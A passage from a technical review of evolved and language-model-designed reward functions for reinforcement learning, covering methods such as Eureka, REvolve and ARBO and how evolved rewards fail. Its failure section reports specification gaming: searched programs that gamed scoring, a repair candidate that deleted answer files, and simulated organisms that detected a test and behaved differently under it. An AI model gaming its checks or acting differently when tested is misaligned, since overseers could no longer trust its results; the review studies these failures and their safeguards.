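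Wang and colleagues also assumed that every agent knows exactly what rewards the others receive, which is rarely true outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removed this assumption. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then uses that prediction to estimate others' rewards from what it sees them do. In Cleanup, these agents produced about as much as agents that knew the others' rewards, but in a version of Harvest they produced less. Mohamed and colleagues designed the social rewards by hand, so they did not test whether evolution can find rewards that rely on such estimates.

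### Evolved rewards for capture the flag

Teammates in capture the flag have less reason to exploit each other, because they win or lose together. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to base, and tagging an opponent sends it back to its own base. Learning is difficult because each player makes 4,500 moves in a five-minute match and then learns only whether its team won, so they evolved rewards for events during the match.

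The reward is a list of 13 weights, one for each kind of event, such as capturing a flag, seeing a teammate capture one, or being tagged. Thirty agents learn and evolve together:

1. The system puts four agents of similar skill into a match on a randomly generated map. Each learns from its own 13 weights.
2. It estimates each agent's strength from the results, using Elo ratings, as in chess.
3. From time to time, it compares an agent with another drawn at random. If one is sufficiently weaker, it gets a copy of the stronger agent's policy, reward weights and learning settings.
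4. Each copied weight has a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. The agent then plays 1,000 games before it can change again.

Selection therefore keeps the rewards that lead to wins, while the agents learn only from the events. This is population-based training, which Wang and colleagues later adapted.

The experimenters still supplied much of the reward. They chose the events and started every weight with a sensible sign, positive for a teammate's capture and negative for an opponent's. Because mutation only multiplied the weights by 0.8 or 1.2, evolution could change their size but not their sign.

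Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. To measure what the evolved rewards added, Jaderberg and colleagues also trained agents on Quake's standard points, which include 6 for capturing a flag and 5 when a teammate does. They then tested pairs of identical agents on a simpler task, collecting flags without opponents:

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---:|
| Playing against itself, standard points | 9 |
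| Population, standard points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards, network with fast and slow parts | 37 |

The rise from 14 to 23 is the best evidence for the evolved rewards, because those two versions otherwise had the same design. The gain could come from better weights or from the way the weights changed during training. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag started large and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag doubled. Agents also defended their base more often towards the end, as one would expect from the larger penalty.

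These changes make it risky to reuse the final reward weights for a new agent. The agents that ended up with those weights had already learned to find and carry flags under earlier rewards, and an untrained agent might need those earlier rewards too.

The complete agents played better than people, both with and against unfamiliar players. In *Capture the Flag*, strong human players won only 21% of their games against agents with a built-in delay of about a quarter of a second (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019). Human participants also rated the agents as more collaborative than other people. The agents' success depended on the population and the network as well as the rewards.

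### What should the group be selected for?

Evolution can find very different rewards for the same game if the fitness measure changes. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, showed this in Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They trained an agent to control one paddle, and its reward at each moment depended only on whether the ball was behind the opponent, between the paddles or behind the agent. The reward in each region could be 0 or 1, which gives eight possible reward functions.

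Muszyński and colleagues trained a separate agent on each reward function, using a neural-network version of Q-learning. After every million steps, they tested the agents on three goals: winning points, losing points and keeping rallies going, which they called cooperation. They dropped the worst reward for each goal and added untried ones, repeating this until one reward was left per goal. The table gives average results over eight tests of 100,000 steps, with the three digits of each reward in the order above.

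| Reward | Points won | Points lost | Steps per rally | Selected for |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | 337 | 495 | 122 | Winning |
| 000 | 0 | 1,342 | 75 | Losing |
| 110 | 180 | 370 | 187 | Long rallies |
| 010 | 86 | 466 | 187 | Not selected |
| Random moves | 64 | 981 | 96 | Not a candidate |

The reward selected for losing is always zero, so it can't have taught the agent to lose. An untrained network may repeat the same move, which would explain why it lost more points than random play. The reward selected for long rallies is more surprising, because it also rewards the agent when the ball gets past the opponent and ends the rally. But on average it did no better than a reward given only while the ball is in play, so its selection may have been luck. There were only eight candidates, so the search could try every one.

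For a group, the fitness measure also determines how evenly its members share the work. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Cleanup, the most productive group had five agents, each rewarded for the others' success, and collected 1,530 apples. The poorest agent got none, and two agents did 96% of the cleaning. A group whose agents had a penalty for inequality and estimates of the others' rewards collected about 12% fewer apples, but shared both the cleaning and the apples about equally. Selection on total apples would favour the unequal group, while selection on the geometric mean, which falls towards zero if any agent gets nothing, would favour the equal group by 270 to 70.

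Fairness need not reduce output much. Gallego had an AI agent redesign the instructions and tools that a language model used to write programs that play Cleanup. Some searches selected designs by the group's total score, and others by the score of its worst-off member. The agent added explicit fairness rules, usually a rota for cleaning, only when designs were selected by the worst-off member's score. With one of the two main language models tested, the rota brought the players' scores close to equality and reduced total output by only 1%.

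## What changes when a language model proposes the new rewards?

AutoRL only tuned weights, and PushGP changed its reward programs at random. A language model, trained on large amounts of text and code, can write a reward program from a description of the task and revise it after seeing the results. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern that later systems follow:

1. The model reads a description of the task and the code that defines what the agent can sense and do.
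2. It writes several reward functions as short Python programs. Each returns the total reward and the separate terms that make it up.
3. A learner trains on each reward function.
4. The system measures each learner's fitness and records how each term changed during training.
5. It turns these results into text and adds them to a new prompt, along with the code of one or more of the best rewards.
6. The model writes new versions, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

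The inner loop is the same as before, and selection still depends on fitness. The model takes over the job of mutation and crossover.

### Edits with a reason behind them

In an example from *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024), people who watched a simulated car drive approved of its lane keeping and speed but ticked a box to indicate that its steering needed work. The reward's steering term, leaving out an adjustable scale factor, was $e^{-s/0.1}$, where $s$ measures how much the last four steering commands vary. The language model, GPT-4, changed it to $e^{-(s/0.1)^2}$. This raises the term from 0.61 to 0.78 for a small variation of 0.05 and lowers it from 0.14 to 0.02 for a large variation of 0.2. The new term therefore penalizes small corrections less and swerving more, as GPT-4's explanation had predicted.

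Random mutation can't use the complaint about steering. It would have to find the right line of the program and a helpful change to it by chance, and each attempt would take a full training run to test. Many random edits also stop ordinary code from running, unlike edits to Push programs. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* argues that unguided edits are unlikely to produce working learning rules for this reason. Reward functions are shorter than learning rules and harder to break, so a language model may help there more by choosing useful edits than by avoiding broken ones.

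The prompt also specifies that the car should stay near the centre of the road, steer smoothly, avoid crashing and drive at 9.0 to 10.5 metres per second. The model therefore has to turn stated goals into terms a learner can use, but it doesn't have to discover what is good, as evolution had to for Ackley and Littman's creatures. Hazra and colleagues renamed the simulator's variables and left its name out of the prompt so that GPT-4 couldn't simply recall published code.

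### People as the fitness function

Eureka keeps only the best reward from each batch and asks the language model for improved versions of it. Hazra and colleagues object that this is a greedy search rather than an evolutionary one, and that it may settle too early on one design. They also object that it needs a fitness formula, and argue that anyone who could write a good formula could write a good reward about as easily. That is plausible for good driving but not in general. Their own fitness formula for a running humanoid is its average forward speed, or zero if it falls, which is easy to write but would be a poor reward to learn from.

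REvolve keeps a population and lets people judge the results:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and the system assigns them at random to 13 sub-populations.
2. For each new candidate, the system picks a sub-population, favouring those with higher average fitness, and then picks parents within it in the same way.
3. Half the time it asks GPT-4 to change one term of a single parent. Otherwise it asks for a combination of the best terms of two parents.
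4. A learner trains on the new reward.
5. Ten people each compare 20 pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, and tick boxes for what was good or needs improvement.
6. The new reward joins its sub-population if its fitness is at least the average there. Rewards occasionally move between sub-populations.

Elo ratings turn the comparisons into fitness. Every reward starts at 1,500, and a reward rated $\sigma_A$ should beat one rated $\sigma_B$ with probability

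$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\sigma_B-\sigma_A)/400}}$$

The winner gains $32(1-E_A)$ points, where $E_A$ is its expected score, and the loser loses the same number. Beating an equally rated reward earns 16 points, and beating one rated 100 points higher earns about 20. Seven generations required 1,400 judgements.

The sub-populations are meant to preserve variety, but they were very small. If 16 rewards are assigned at random to 13 sub-populations, three or four start empty on average, and seven generations of 16 supply an average of fewer than nine rewards to each. Hazra and colleagues found that crossover alone did better than mutation alone and that both together did best. That comparison doesn't show whether dividing the population helped.

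The experiments used three simulated tasks: driving, running as a humanoid, and opening a door with a robotic hand. Each driving learner trained for 500,000 steps, and a generation took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs, so a full search took about two weeks. The experiments included only two searches per condition.

The best REvolve reward scored 0.84 on a hand-written measure of driving that combines speed, position and collisions, and the best expert-designed reward scored 0.65. However, Hazra and colleagues list only 17 weight settings for the expert's reward, while each REvolve search included about 112 rewards. In comparisons by new judges, REvolve's car earned an Elo rating of 1,575. A human driver earned 1,586, Eureka with the same kind of human feedback earned 1,499, and the expert's reward earned 1,397. By the Elo formula, REvolve's car should win about 61% of comparisons with Eureka's.

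Human feedback also improved scores on the hand-written measures. The humanoid averaged a speed of 5.67 with human feedback and 4.71 with a fitness formula, even though the search using the formula selected directly for speed. Human feedback changed both the selection and the comments that GPT-4 received, and the comments may have helped more.

### What the best driving reward pays for

REvolve's best driving reward has five terms:

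| Situation | Reward before the final step |
|---|---:|
| Collision | −100, replacing all other terms |
| Speed below 4.5 m/s | −10, replacing all terms but a collision |
| Speed from 9.0 to 10.5 m/s | 1.52 to 1.76, highest in the middle |
| Any other speed | 0.24 |
| Distance $d$ from the centre of the road, in metres | $e^{-d/0.1}$, at most 1 |
| Variation $s$ in steering | $0.5\,e^{-s/0.1}$, at most 0.5 |

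The last step of the program limits the total reward to between −1 and 1. At the target speed, the speed term alone exceeds 1, so the car receives exactly 1 wherever it is on the road and however it steers. The terms for centring and smoothness affect the reward only at other speeds. Collisions and very slow driving both give −1, although the penalty for a collision seems to be ten times larger before the limit is applied.

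The car still learns to drive well with this reward because a collision ends the episode, so it has to stay on the road to keep receiving 1 per step. The best reward from the search without human feedback is even cruder. One of its terms reaches 1 whenever nothing is within 20 metres ahead, so on a clear road the car gets the maximum at any speed above 4.5 metres per second. It scored 0.81, almost as high as the other reward.

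The best reward for opening a door contains a term with the wrong sign. The code describes it as a penalty for the distance $d$ between the hand and the handle, but the formula is $-e^{-d/10}$, which is most negative when the hand is touching the handle. The effect is small compared with a bonus of 100 for opening the door, so there was little selection pressure to remove the term.

Hazra and colleagues present readable code as an advantage over learned reward models, and these faults are easy to find by reading the code. But a language model's comments describe what the code is meant to do, and selection tests only the resulting behaviour. Unlike Sheikh and colleagues' helicopter reward, this driving reward passed a test with new learners. In an unfamiliar landscape, cars trained on it from scratch drove for an average of 1,146 of 1,500 steps, compared with 759 for Eureka's reward. In heavier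 traffic, they drove for only 135 of 1,000 steps, and Eureka's cars for 99.

### Testing rewards without full training

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by testing rewards in three stages. The robot must cross a 12-metre-wide square among up to 20 simulated people, who avoid each other but ignore the robot. The search starts from a simple human-written reward and keeps eight candidates.

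The first stage scores candidate rewards without training a learner. The system takes recordings of 100 scenes, each with ten robot trajectories, and ranks the trajectories by a simple rule that puts success above progress and progress above collision. It then ranks them by the reward each would have collected under the candidate reward function. The candidate's score is the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. The search runs for ten generations of mutation, crossover and new random candidates, and each generation takes only minutes of computing.

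The second stage trains a small network on each reward for 8,000 steps, reports the network's successes and failures to the language model, and repeats this 16 times. The third stage trains full-sized networks for 10 million steps and allows three rounds of changes. If all eight candidates go through the second stage, as the published pseudocode specifies, that stage takes about a million steps in total, a tenth of one full training run.

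Recordings contain only behaviour that some robot has already produced, so they can miss faults in a reward that only new behaviour would expose. In the corridor with food at one end, the reward for standing beside the food would look good on recordings in which every agent that reached the food went on to eat it. Its fault appears only when a learner finds that it can collect the reward by staying beside the food without eating.

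Zhao and colleagues compared the final rewards using the same network and training method. CrowdNav++ is an existing navigation system with a hand-written reward, and CARD is another method that uses a language model to design rewards.

| Reward | Success | Collisions | Time spent in people's predicted paths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CrowdNav++ | 89.4% | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
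| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

EvoNav's robot collided least but spent nearly twice as much time in people's way as the robot with the hand-written reward. Real people would have to step aside for the robot, but the simulated people never do. Zhao and colleagues describe evolved rewards that penalise closeness to people more steeply at short range, give more weight to the goal as the robot approaches it, and discourage detours. The first two features would encourage a robot to pass through gaps as long as it doesn't touch anyone.

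Most of the gain came from the second stage. The success rate was 90.1% after the first stage, within the margin of error of the hand-written reward, then 92.9% after the second and 93.2% after the third. The third stage reduced collisions, but the robot ran out of time more often. The search cost $4.81, compared with $18.02 for CARD, although it used ten times as much text.

The method relies on low-compute tests ranking rewards in the same order as full training. Zhao and colleagues support this by showing that scores have similar distributions in the second and third stages, but the distributions could match even if the best rewards in one stage were the worst in the other. Their stage-by-stage results are better evidence because they show that the low-compute stages led to a reward that worked after full training.

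### Dividing the work into roles

R²E gives one language model three sets of instructions. As the Explorer, the model looks for unusual reward terms. As the Guardian, it makes small changes to stabilise the best reward so far, and as the Evolver, it combines two good rewards and varies the result. All three roles draw on a pool of the five best rewards found so far, so a good design is kept even if the next round goes badly. Chang and colleagues point out that Eureka can lose good designs because it builds only on the previous round.

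After a first round without roles, each round's 16 candidates are divided among three roles. The Explorer starts with 12 and the Guardian and Evolver with two each, but by the end the Explorer has none and the other two have eight each. In a task with a robotic hand, the Explorer's rewards led to an average score of 4.9, the Guardian's to 18.8 and the Evolver's to 17.7. The Explorer's results also varied most, as expected from riskier proposals. Removing any one role or keeping the division of candidates constant made the final result worse.

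Each search tested 80 rewards. Chang and colleagues used 14 simulated tasks, eight of which involve two robotic hands, and R²E had the highest average result in all of them. For the other six, they put the scores on a scale where 0 is the result of rewarding only task success and 1 is the result of the benchmark's hand-written reward. One of these tasks, opening a cabinet, has a large influence on the average:

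| Method | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve, without human feedback | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

RF-Agent organises its candidates as a search tree. Chang and colleagues report 1.85 for REvolve, but their individual task scores give 1.97. The hand-written cabinet reward scored 0.12, so R²E's score of 1.00 counts as more than eight times human performance. Without the cabinet task, the order of the methods stays the same but the differences are much smaller.

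When Chang and colleagues kept 16 rewards in the pool instead of five, the score for a four-legged robot fell from 7.3 to 3.8, and results on three other tasks fell too. They explain that with a large pool, the search more often uses poor rewards as parents for new ones. Preserving weaker rewards for variety, as REvolve does, can therefore waste training runs when a search has only 80 candidates.

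### Letting the model run the search

In all these systems, a fixed script selects which past results go into the model's prompt. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, examined a tree-based search and found that 79% of the rewards it tested never appeared in a later prompt. The system had run training with these rewards but then did not use the results, including error messages and records of which terms had failed.

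The paper's alternative, ARBO, is an agent that can search files and run commands. It can read every reward tested so far, along with its score, training curves and any error messages, and it keeps notes on what it thinks went wrong. In each round it decides what to read and then writes new candidates. It can't run the evaluation itself or alter the recorded results. Under the one remaining scripted rule, it tries new designs for the first five rounds and again after 20 rounds without improvement, and otherwise refines the best reward so far.

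Li and colleagues compared six methods on ten tasks with two robotic hands. Each method used the same language model and could test 128 rewards. R★ alternates between changing a reward's structure and tuning its numbers. ShinkaEvolve is a general method for evolving programs. The last column counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Method | Average success | Tokens per candidate |
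|---|---:|---:|
| ARBO | 91.8% | 199,000 |
| Eureka | 79.2% | 7,400 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 74.1% | 27,000 |
| RF-Agent | 70.7% | 21,000 |
| REvolve, without human feedback | 65.5% | 7,400 |
| R★ | 64.0% | 9,500 |

Agents rewarded only for success succeeded 1.4% of the time. ARBO's largest lead was in grasping and placing an object, where it reached 98% and no other method exceeded 53%. It also did best at running a simulated power grid, but in traffic-signal control, where feedback on delays is plentiful, all the methods performed similarly.

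These scores favour lucky results, because each is the best of up to 128 training runs that all used the same random seed. ARBO also depends on a capable model, and made almost no progress with one that doesn't reason before answering. On the power grid, an ordinary coding agent without ARBO's records and schedule lost most of the gain, so the improvement doesn't come simply from giving a model more freedom.

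### Does evolution do the work?

A language model might write a good reward by chance if it makes enough independent attempts, so a test of whether evolution helps has to give evolution and independent sampling the same resources. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that giving both the same number of candidates doesn't achieve this. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs and their results, so each new program uses about six times as many tokens as one written from the task description alone.

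One paper tested three evolutionary methods on five problems in mathematics and computer systems, none of which involved rewards. With equal numbers of tokens, and after excluding programs that gamed the scoring, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, the advantage was 23 to 28%. The average advantage was 8.5% with equal numbers of candidates and 6.9% with equal tokens, a smaller difference than the paper's title suggests. With another language model, on the three systems problems, the advantage at equal tokens averaged 30%. Evolution was also still improving when the comparison ended, while sampling had nearly stopped improving.

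Token counts are a good measure of total compute when testing a program takes little compute. But testing a reward requires training a learner, which took about 50 GPU-hours per candidate in REvolve's driving task. Testing six times as many independent rewards would take nearly six times the total compute, so matching the number of candidates comes much closer to matching compute than matching tokens does.

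ARBO uses so many tokens that it is a useful check on whether token costs change the comparison between methods. Training a learner on each of its 128 candidate rewards took about an hour. At the prices in Zhao and colleagues' cost comparison, the training would cost roughly $64, and tokens would add $7 for ARBO or 30 cents for Eureka. Those prices are for a different model, but the token bill would have to be many times larger to change the result, since Li and colleagues report that ARBO had already passed every rival's final score after 64 candidates. EvoNav's first stage, however, trains no learners, so tokens are a large part of its cost, and independent sampling would be a serious competitor there.

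Training can also take fewer resources if candidates share experience. Li and colleagues (2025) describe LaRes, in which candidates draw on one store of past experience, relabelled with new rewards.

The best evidence on evolution itself comes from Chang and colleagues, who varied the number of rounds and the number of candidates per round. A search with one round is independent sampling, because the model writes every candidate without results from earlier ones.

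| Rounds × candidates | Total | Four-legged robot | Robotic hand | Turning a pen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.8 | 16.6 | 39% |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.1 | 19.1 | 60% |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.6 | 20.9 | 75% |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.8 | 20.6 | 65% |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.3 | 23.4 | 90% |

Twenty candidate rewards written over five rounds did clearly better than 16 written all at once, and 40 over five rounds did better than 48 over three. Learning from earlier results therefore seems to matter more than the number of attempts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because retraining a winning reward several times shows how much training results vary, but not how much the outcome would vary if the search were repeated. A stronger test would compare 80 independent rewards with 80 evolved ones over many searches.

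The benefit of keeping a population is less clear. REvolve beat Eureka in Hazra and colleagues' tests and on average across Chang and colleagues' six tasks, but lost to it by 14 percentage points in Li and colleagues' tests. The tests used different tasks, language models and batch sizes. The first two groups tested 16 rewards per round for seven or five rounds. Li and colleagues tested four per round, which gave Eureka 32 rounds to improve its best reward. More rounds give a greedy search like Eureka's more chances to recover from a poor choice, so the number of rounds may explain the reversal. Running both methods on the same tasks with each batch size would show whether it does.

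## How do evolved rewards fail?

Selection keeps the reward functions whose agents score well in one particular search, whether new candidates come from random mutation or from a language model. A reward function can succeed because of a peculiarity in that search's fitness measure, learner, tasks or random numbers. It fails when its agents no longer do what the search was meant to make them do. A difference between reward and fitness doesn't always cause failure, since an inaccurate reward can still train agents well.

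### Gaps in the fitness measure

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and measured their fitness on land as their average speed over a ten-second life. He wanted them to walk or crawl, but according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), he got tall, stiff creatures that fell over. Tall bodies gained speed as they fell, so they scored well without working limbs. Sims removed the advantage by letting each creature settle before he began measuring.

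A corrected measure can still be exploited. When Krcah bred creatures to jump, he first measured the greatest height of their centre of gravity, and some became motionless towers. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. The highest-scoring creatures now had a heavy head on a long pole. They scored nearly ten times as well as before without jumping, by toppling head first and swinging their foot into the air.

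Learning agents can also score well without learning what was intended. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn in each lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network was right every time if it treated each object as the opposite of the last one. Randomizing the order of the objects solved the problem.

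In all three cases, evolution changed bodies or networks, whereas an evolved reward exploits a gap indirectly, by teaching a learner to do so. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) used Eureka, an automated search, to design a reward for a four-legged robot that had to run at 2 metres per second. Fitness was the sum over all steps of $\exp(-(v-2)^2/0.25)$, where $v$ is the forward speed. The resulting reward had terms for speed, smooth commands and little rotation. In simulation, the robot ran at 1.83 metres per second with three feet and a hip dragging along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

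Ma and colleagues then added safety instructions to the language model's prompt, asking for a steady torso at a height of 34 centimetres and smooth leg movements within the joints' limits. The new reward multiplies its terms, so speed can't make up for bad posture, and a torso 14 centimetres too low halves the reward. The robot ran at 1.70 metres per second in simulation and 1.21 in the real world. Varying friction, weight and other physical properties during training raised its average real-world speed to 1.66, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed set-up.

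The instructions improved the candidates but did not close the gap in the fitness measure. At a steady speed, the formula gives the dragging robot 0.89 per step and the safer robot 0.70, so selection would have kept the worse reward if both had competed in one search.

Selection also spreads an exploit once it appears. In program searches by Oved and colleagues, which didn't involve rewards, the top-scoring program for scheduling 300 transactions scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used this trick. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for software repairs in which one candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which the other candidates also got perfect scores.

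The best safeguard is to check the winners against something that selection did not use. Oved and colleagues reran a program only when it was about to become the best so far and counted the transactions it scheduled, which took about six reruns per search instead of 200. In another task, programs submitted false data about a network's costs, and rerunning them was not enough to expose this; only a comparison with the real network did. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes checking more automatic by using diagnostics to flag misspecified rewards while a language model refines them. However, rules based on success give false alarms in walking and running tasks, which have no clear line between success and failure.

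A test is no longer an independent check if its result decides which candidates survive. Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop replicating in response.

### Rewards that suit one learner

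Selection tests a reward with a particular learner, so the reward may not suit a different one. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a version of the Hungry-Thirsty task. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions, each defined by four numbers, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents were not hungry. Then they changed one setting of the learner and ranked the rewards again.

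Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. When the discount factor $\gamma$ changed from 0.99 to 0.8, tau between the two rankings of rewards was 0.07. Ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on which of two rewards was better only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When the learning rate changed, tau was 0.11. Across four learning algorithms, compared on 107 rewards, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

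One of the 5,196 rewards gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 retests, agents with $\gamma = 0.8$ were not hungry for about 94,000 of 400,000 steps, compared with about 13,000 for agents with $\gamma = 0.99$. The likely reason is that negative rewards encourage exploration, as in the original Hungry-Thirsty task. An agent that receives −1 at nearly every step should eventually expect a discounted total of about $-1/(1-\gamma)$, which is −5 for $\gamma = 0.8$ and −100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. It keeps exploring until its estimates have fallen that far, which takes much longer with the higher discount factor.

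The low correlations probably make the problem look worse than it is. If many of the rewards lead to similar results, their order is random, which alone brings tau closer to zero. But in 16 of 18 comparisons, the best reward for one setting did significantly better there than a leading reward from another. For two of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the task's own reward, which gives 1 for every step when the agent isn't hungry.

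These rewards came from a grid of values or from 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, not from evolution. The lesson still applies to evolution, because a search that trains only one kind of learner cannot favour rewards that suit others. Booth and colleagues suggest searching for the reward and the learner's settings together, instead of fixing the reward first as AutoRL did. That should produce a well-matched pair, but to get a reward that also works with other learners, the fitness measure would have to average over several of them.

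Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) found in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* that rewards can carry over to new learners. Their reward function is a neural network whose input is the agent's whole history, including the task rewards it has received. They trained this network by gradient steps rather than evolution, over many lifetimes that each started with a random policy and a newly drawn task. The learned rewards also worked for other kinds of learner and when actions had changed effects, while inherited policies did not generalise well. This is compatible with Booth and colleagues' results, because a reward can be useful to a new learner without being the best one for it, and a reward that depends on an agent's history can adjust in ways that four fixed numbers can't.

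### Rewards that suit the tasks used for selection

Whether a reward works can also depend on the layout of the world. One of Booth and colleagues' participants chose a reward of 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. This reward makes eating the best plan when food and water are in neighbouring corners. When they are in opposite corners, the agent is likely to become thirsty on the way to the food, so the best plan is to stay beside the water and never eat. Of the 30 participants' final rewards, 25 were correct for neighbouring corners and only 14 for opposite ones.

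*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* directly tests whether rewards found by search transfer to a new task. Its reward functions give an agent four needs, which it relieves by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing a door. The agent receives a reward for relieving a need, in addition to the task's own reward. CMA-ES and a random search each selected a reward function on two tasks that involve a key and a door. Then 20 new learners trained with each reward function on a task with several doors. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training.

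| Added reward | Selection task with one door | New task with several doors |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Chosen by random search | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Chosen by CMA-ES | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Designed by hand | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The searched rewards clearly helped on the new task, but only four of the 20 learners with the CMA-ES reward mastered it, compared with all 20 with the hand-designed reward. This is plausibly because the CMA-ES reward is given for only one door per episode. That is enough when there is one door, but when there are several, an agent can use up the reward before it reaches the locked door it needs to open. The hand-designed reward is given only for the locked door. Nobody has tested this explanation, because the experiment's records don't include which doors the agents opened.

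The CMA-ES reward stopped helping when agents got the free action that resets their needs. The added reward can bring at most 0.64 in an episode, the value of relieving every need from its starting level. With the reset action, an agent collects all of it in one step and then gets nothing extra for picking up the key or opening the door. The average success rate on the one-door task fell from 0.83 to 0.14, half of what the task's own reward achieved. The agents failed because the added reward no longer guided them to the key, not because they reset their needs constantly. Late in training they chose the reset action on 8% of steps, less often than if they had chosen at random.

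To prevent such failures, a search can include more varied tasks, along with any shortcuts the designer expects agents to find, because selection can't remove a weakness that never affects fitness during the search. Some designs also carry over to new tasks better than others. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which evolves whole learning programs, a program evolved on the simplest walking task beat the standard method on seven of eight other robot tasks. Formulas that rescale each number separately worked on new tasks, while those that depend on running statistics did not.

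### Rewards that fall behind

Learning can change an agent's policy within its lifetime, but under ordinary evolution an outdated reward lasts until selection replaces it, which may take many generations. This is a problem if the best reward keeps changing, as Abrantes and colleagues argue it does when agents evolve together. Populations in Bailey's work died out because of this delay when coins were strongly poisonous. Better learning can make the problem worse, because a good learner pursues an outdated reward more effectively. Selection may also be slow to correct the reward if good inborn behaviour makes up for its faults.

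Abrantes and colleagues' solution is to stop evolving the reward. They define one that depends only on surviving copies of the agent's genes, so that it stays valid when food, predators or competitors change. If each genome has $N$ genes, the kinship of agents $i$ and $j$ is the share of genes that match, and the reward for each step that agent $i$ survives is the total kinship of everyone alive:

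$$k(i,j) = \frac{\text{number of matching genes}}{N}, \qquad r_t^i = \sum_{j\ \text{alive}} k(i,j)$$

The sum includes the agent itself, so an agent with two living children that each share half its genes receives 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 per step. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the relatives that live on:

$$r_{\text{final}}^i = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \gamma^n \sum_{j\ \text{alive } n \text{ steps later}} k(i,j)$$

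If both children lived forever and $\gamma$ were 0.9, this would come to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent can therefore gain by sacrificing itself if that saves enough relatives. In practice, the system estimates the final reward from the surviving relatives' expected future rewards.

Abrantes and colleagues ran an experiment in a grid world where five families of identical agents gather food, attack each other and reproduce. At first the agents learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Violence within families rose once the agents gathered enough food to reproduce, then fell when they learned to recognise their kin. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on their stored food. Lifespans shortened, but the population grew.

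When two families of these agents shared a world with two families whose policies evolved directly through CMA-ES, the CMA-ES families consistently died out. In a second world, where each child inherited a random half of each parent's 32 genes, the survival of the founders' genes improved steadily during training, but there was no rival method for comparison.

The proposal by Abrantes and colleagues assumes that something outside the agents knows every genome and can keep counting an agent's relatives after its death, which they acknowledge is possible only in a simulation. Their reward also gives up the main advantage of an evolved reward, the ability to reward useful steps along the way. They used a denser version in some experiments, including the one in which old agents let relatives eat them. The genes in these worlds serve only as family labels and have no effect on behaviour. The comparison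 was with evolved policies, so it doesn't show whether populations with evolving rewards would have done worse.

### Drives that are missing

A reward can omit something that a population needs. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008), in *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, simulated agents that decide whether to mate. The world starts with 500 agents, 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones, and a poisonous plant takes away twice the energy that an edible one gives. Agents can mate from the age of 1,000 steps. Each parent gives a third of its energy to the child, which inherits the parents' inborn preferences but nothing they learned.

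Without learning, the population died out after about 1,000 steps. Evolution had hardly begun by then, because the oldest agents started at age 365 steps and couldn't mate before step 635. Griffioen and colleagues then let the agents learn, with each action's energy gain or loss as the reward. The population lasted longer but had almost vanished by step 15,000. Mating usually uses more energy than any other action, so the agents learned to avoid it. They reproduced about once every 3,000 steps, but their average age was only 1,000 steps.

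When mating brought a fixed reward instead, the population survived. Even a reward of zero was enough, since most other actions used up energy and so brought negative rewards. Larger rewards led to more mating. But learning still kept alive many agents that saved energy by doing nothing and never learned to avoid poison, which is an example of the hiding effect.

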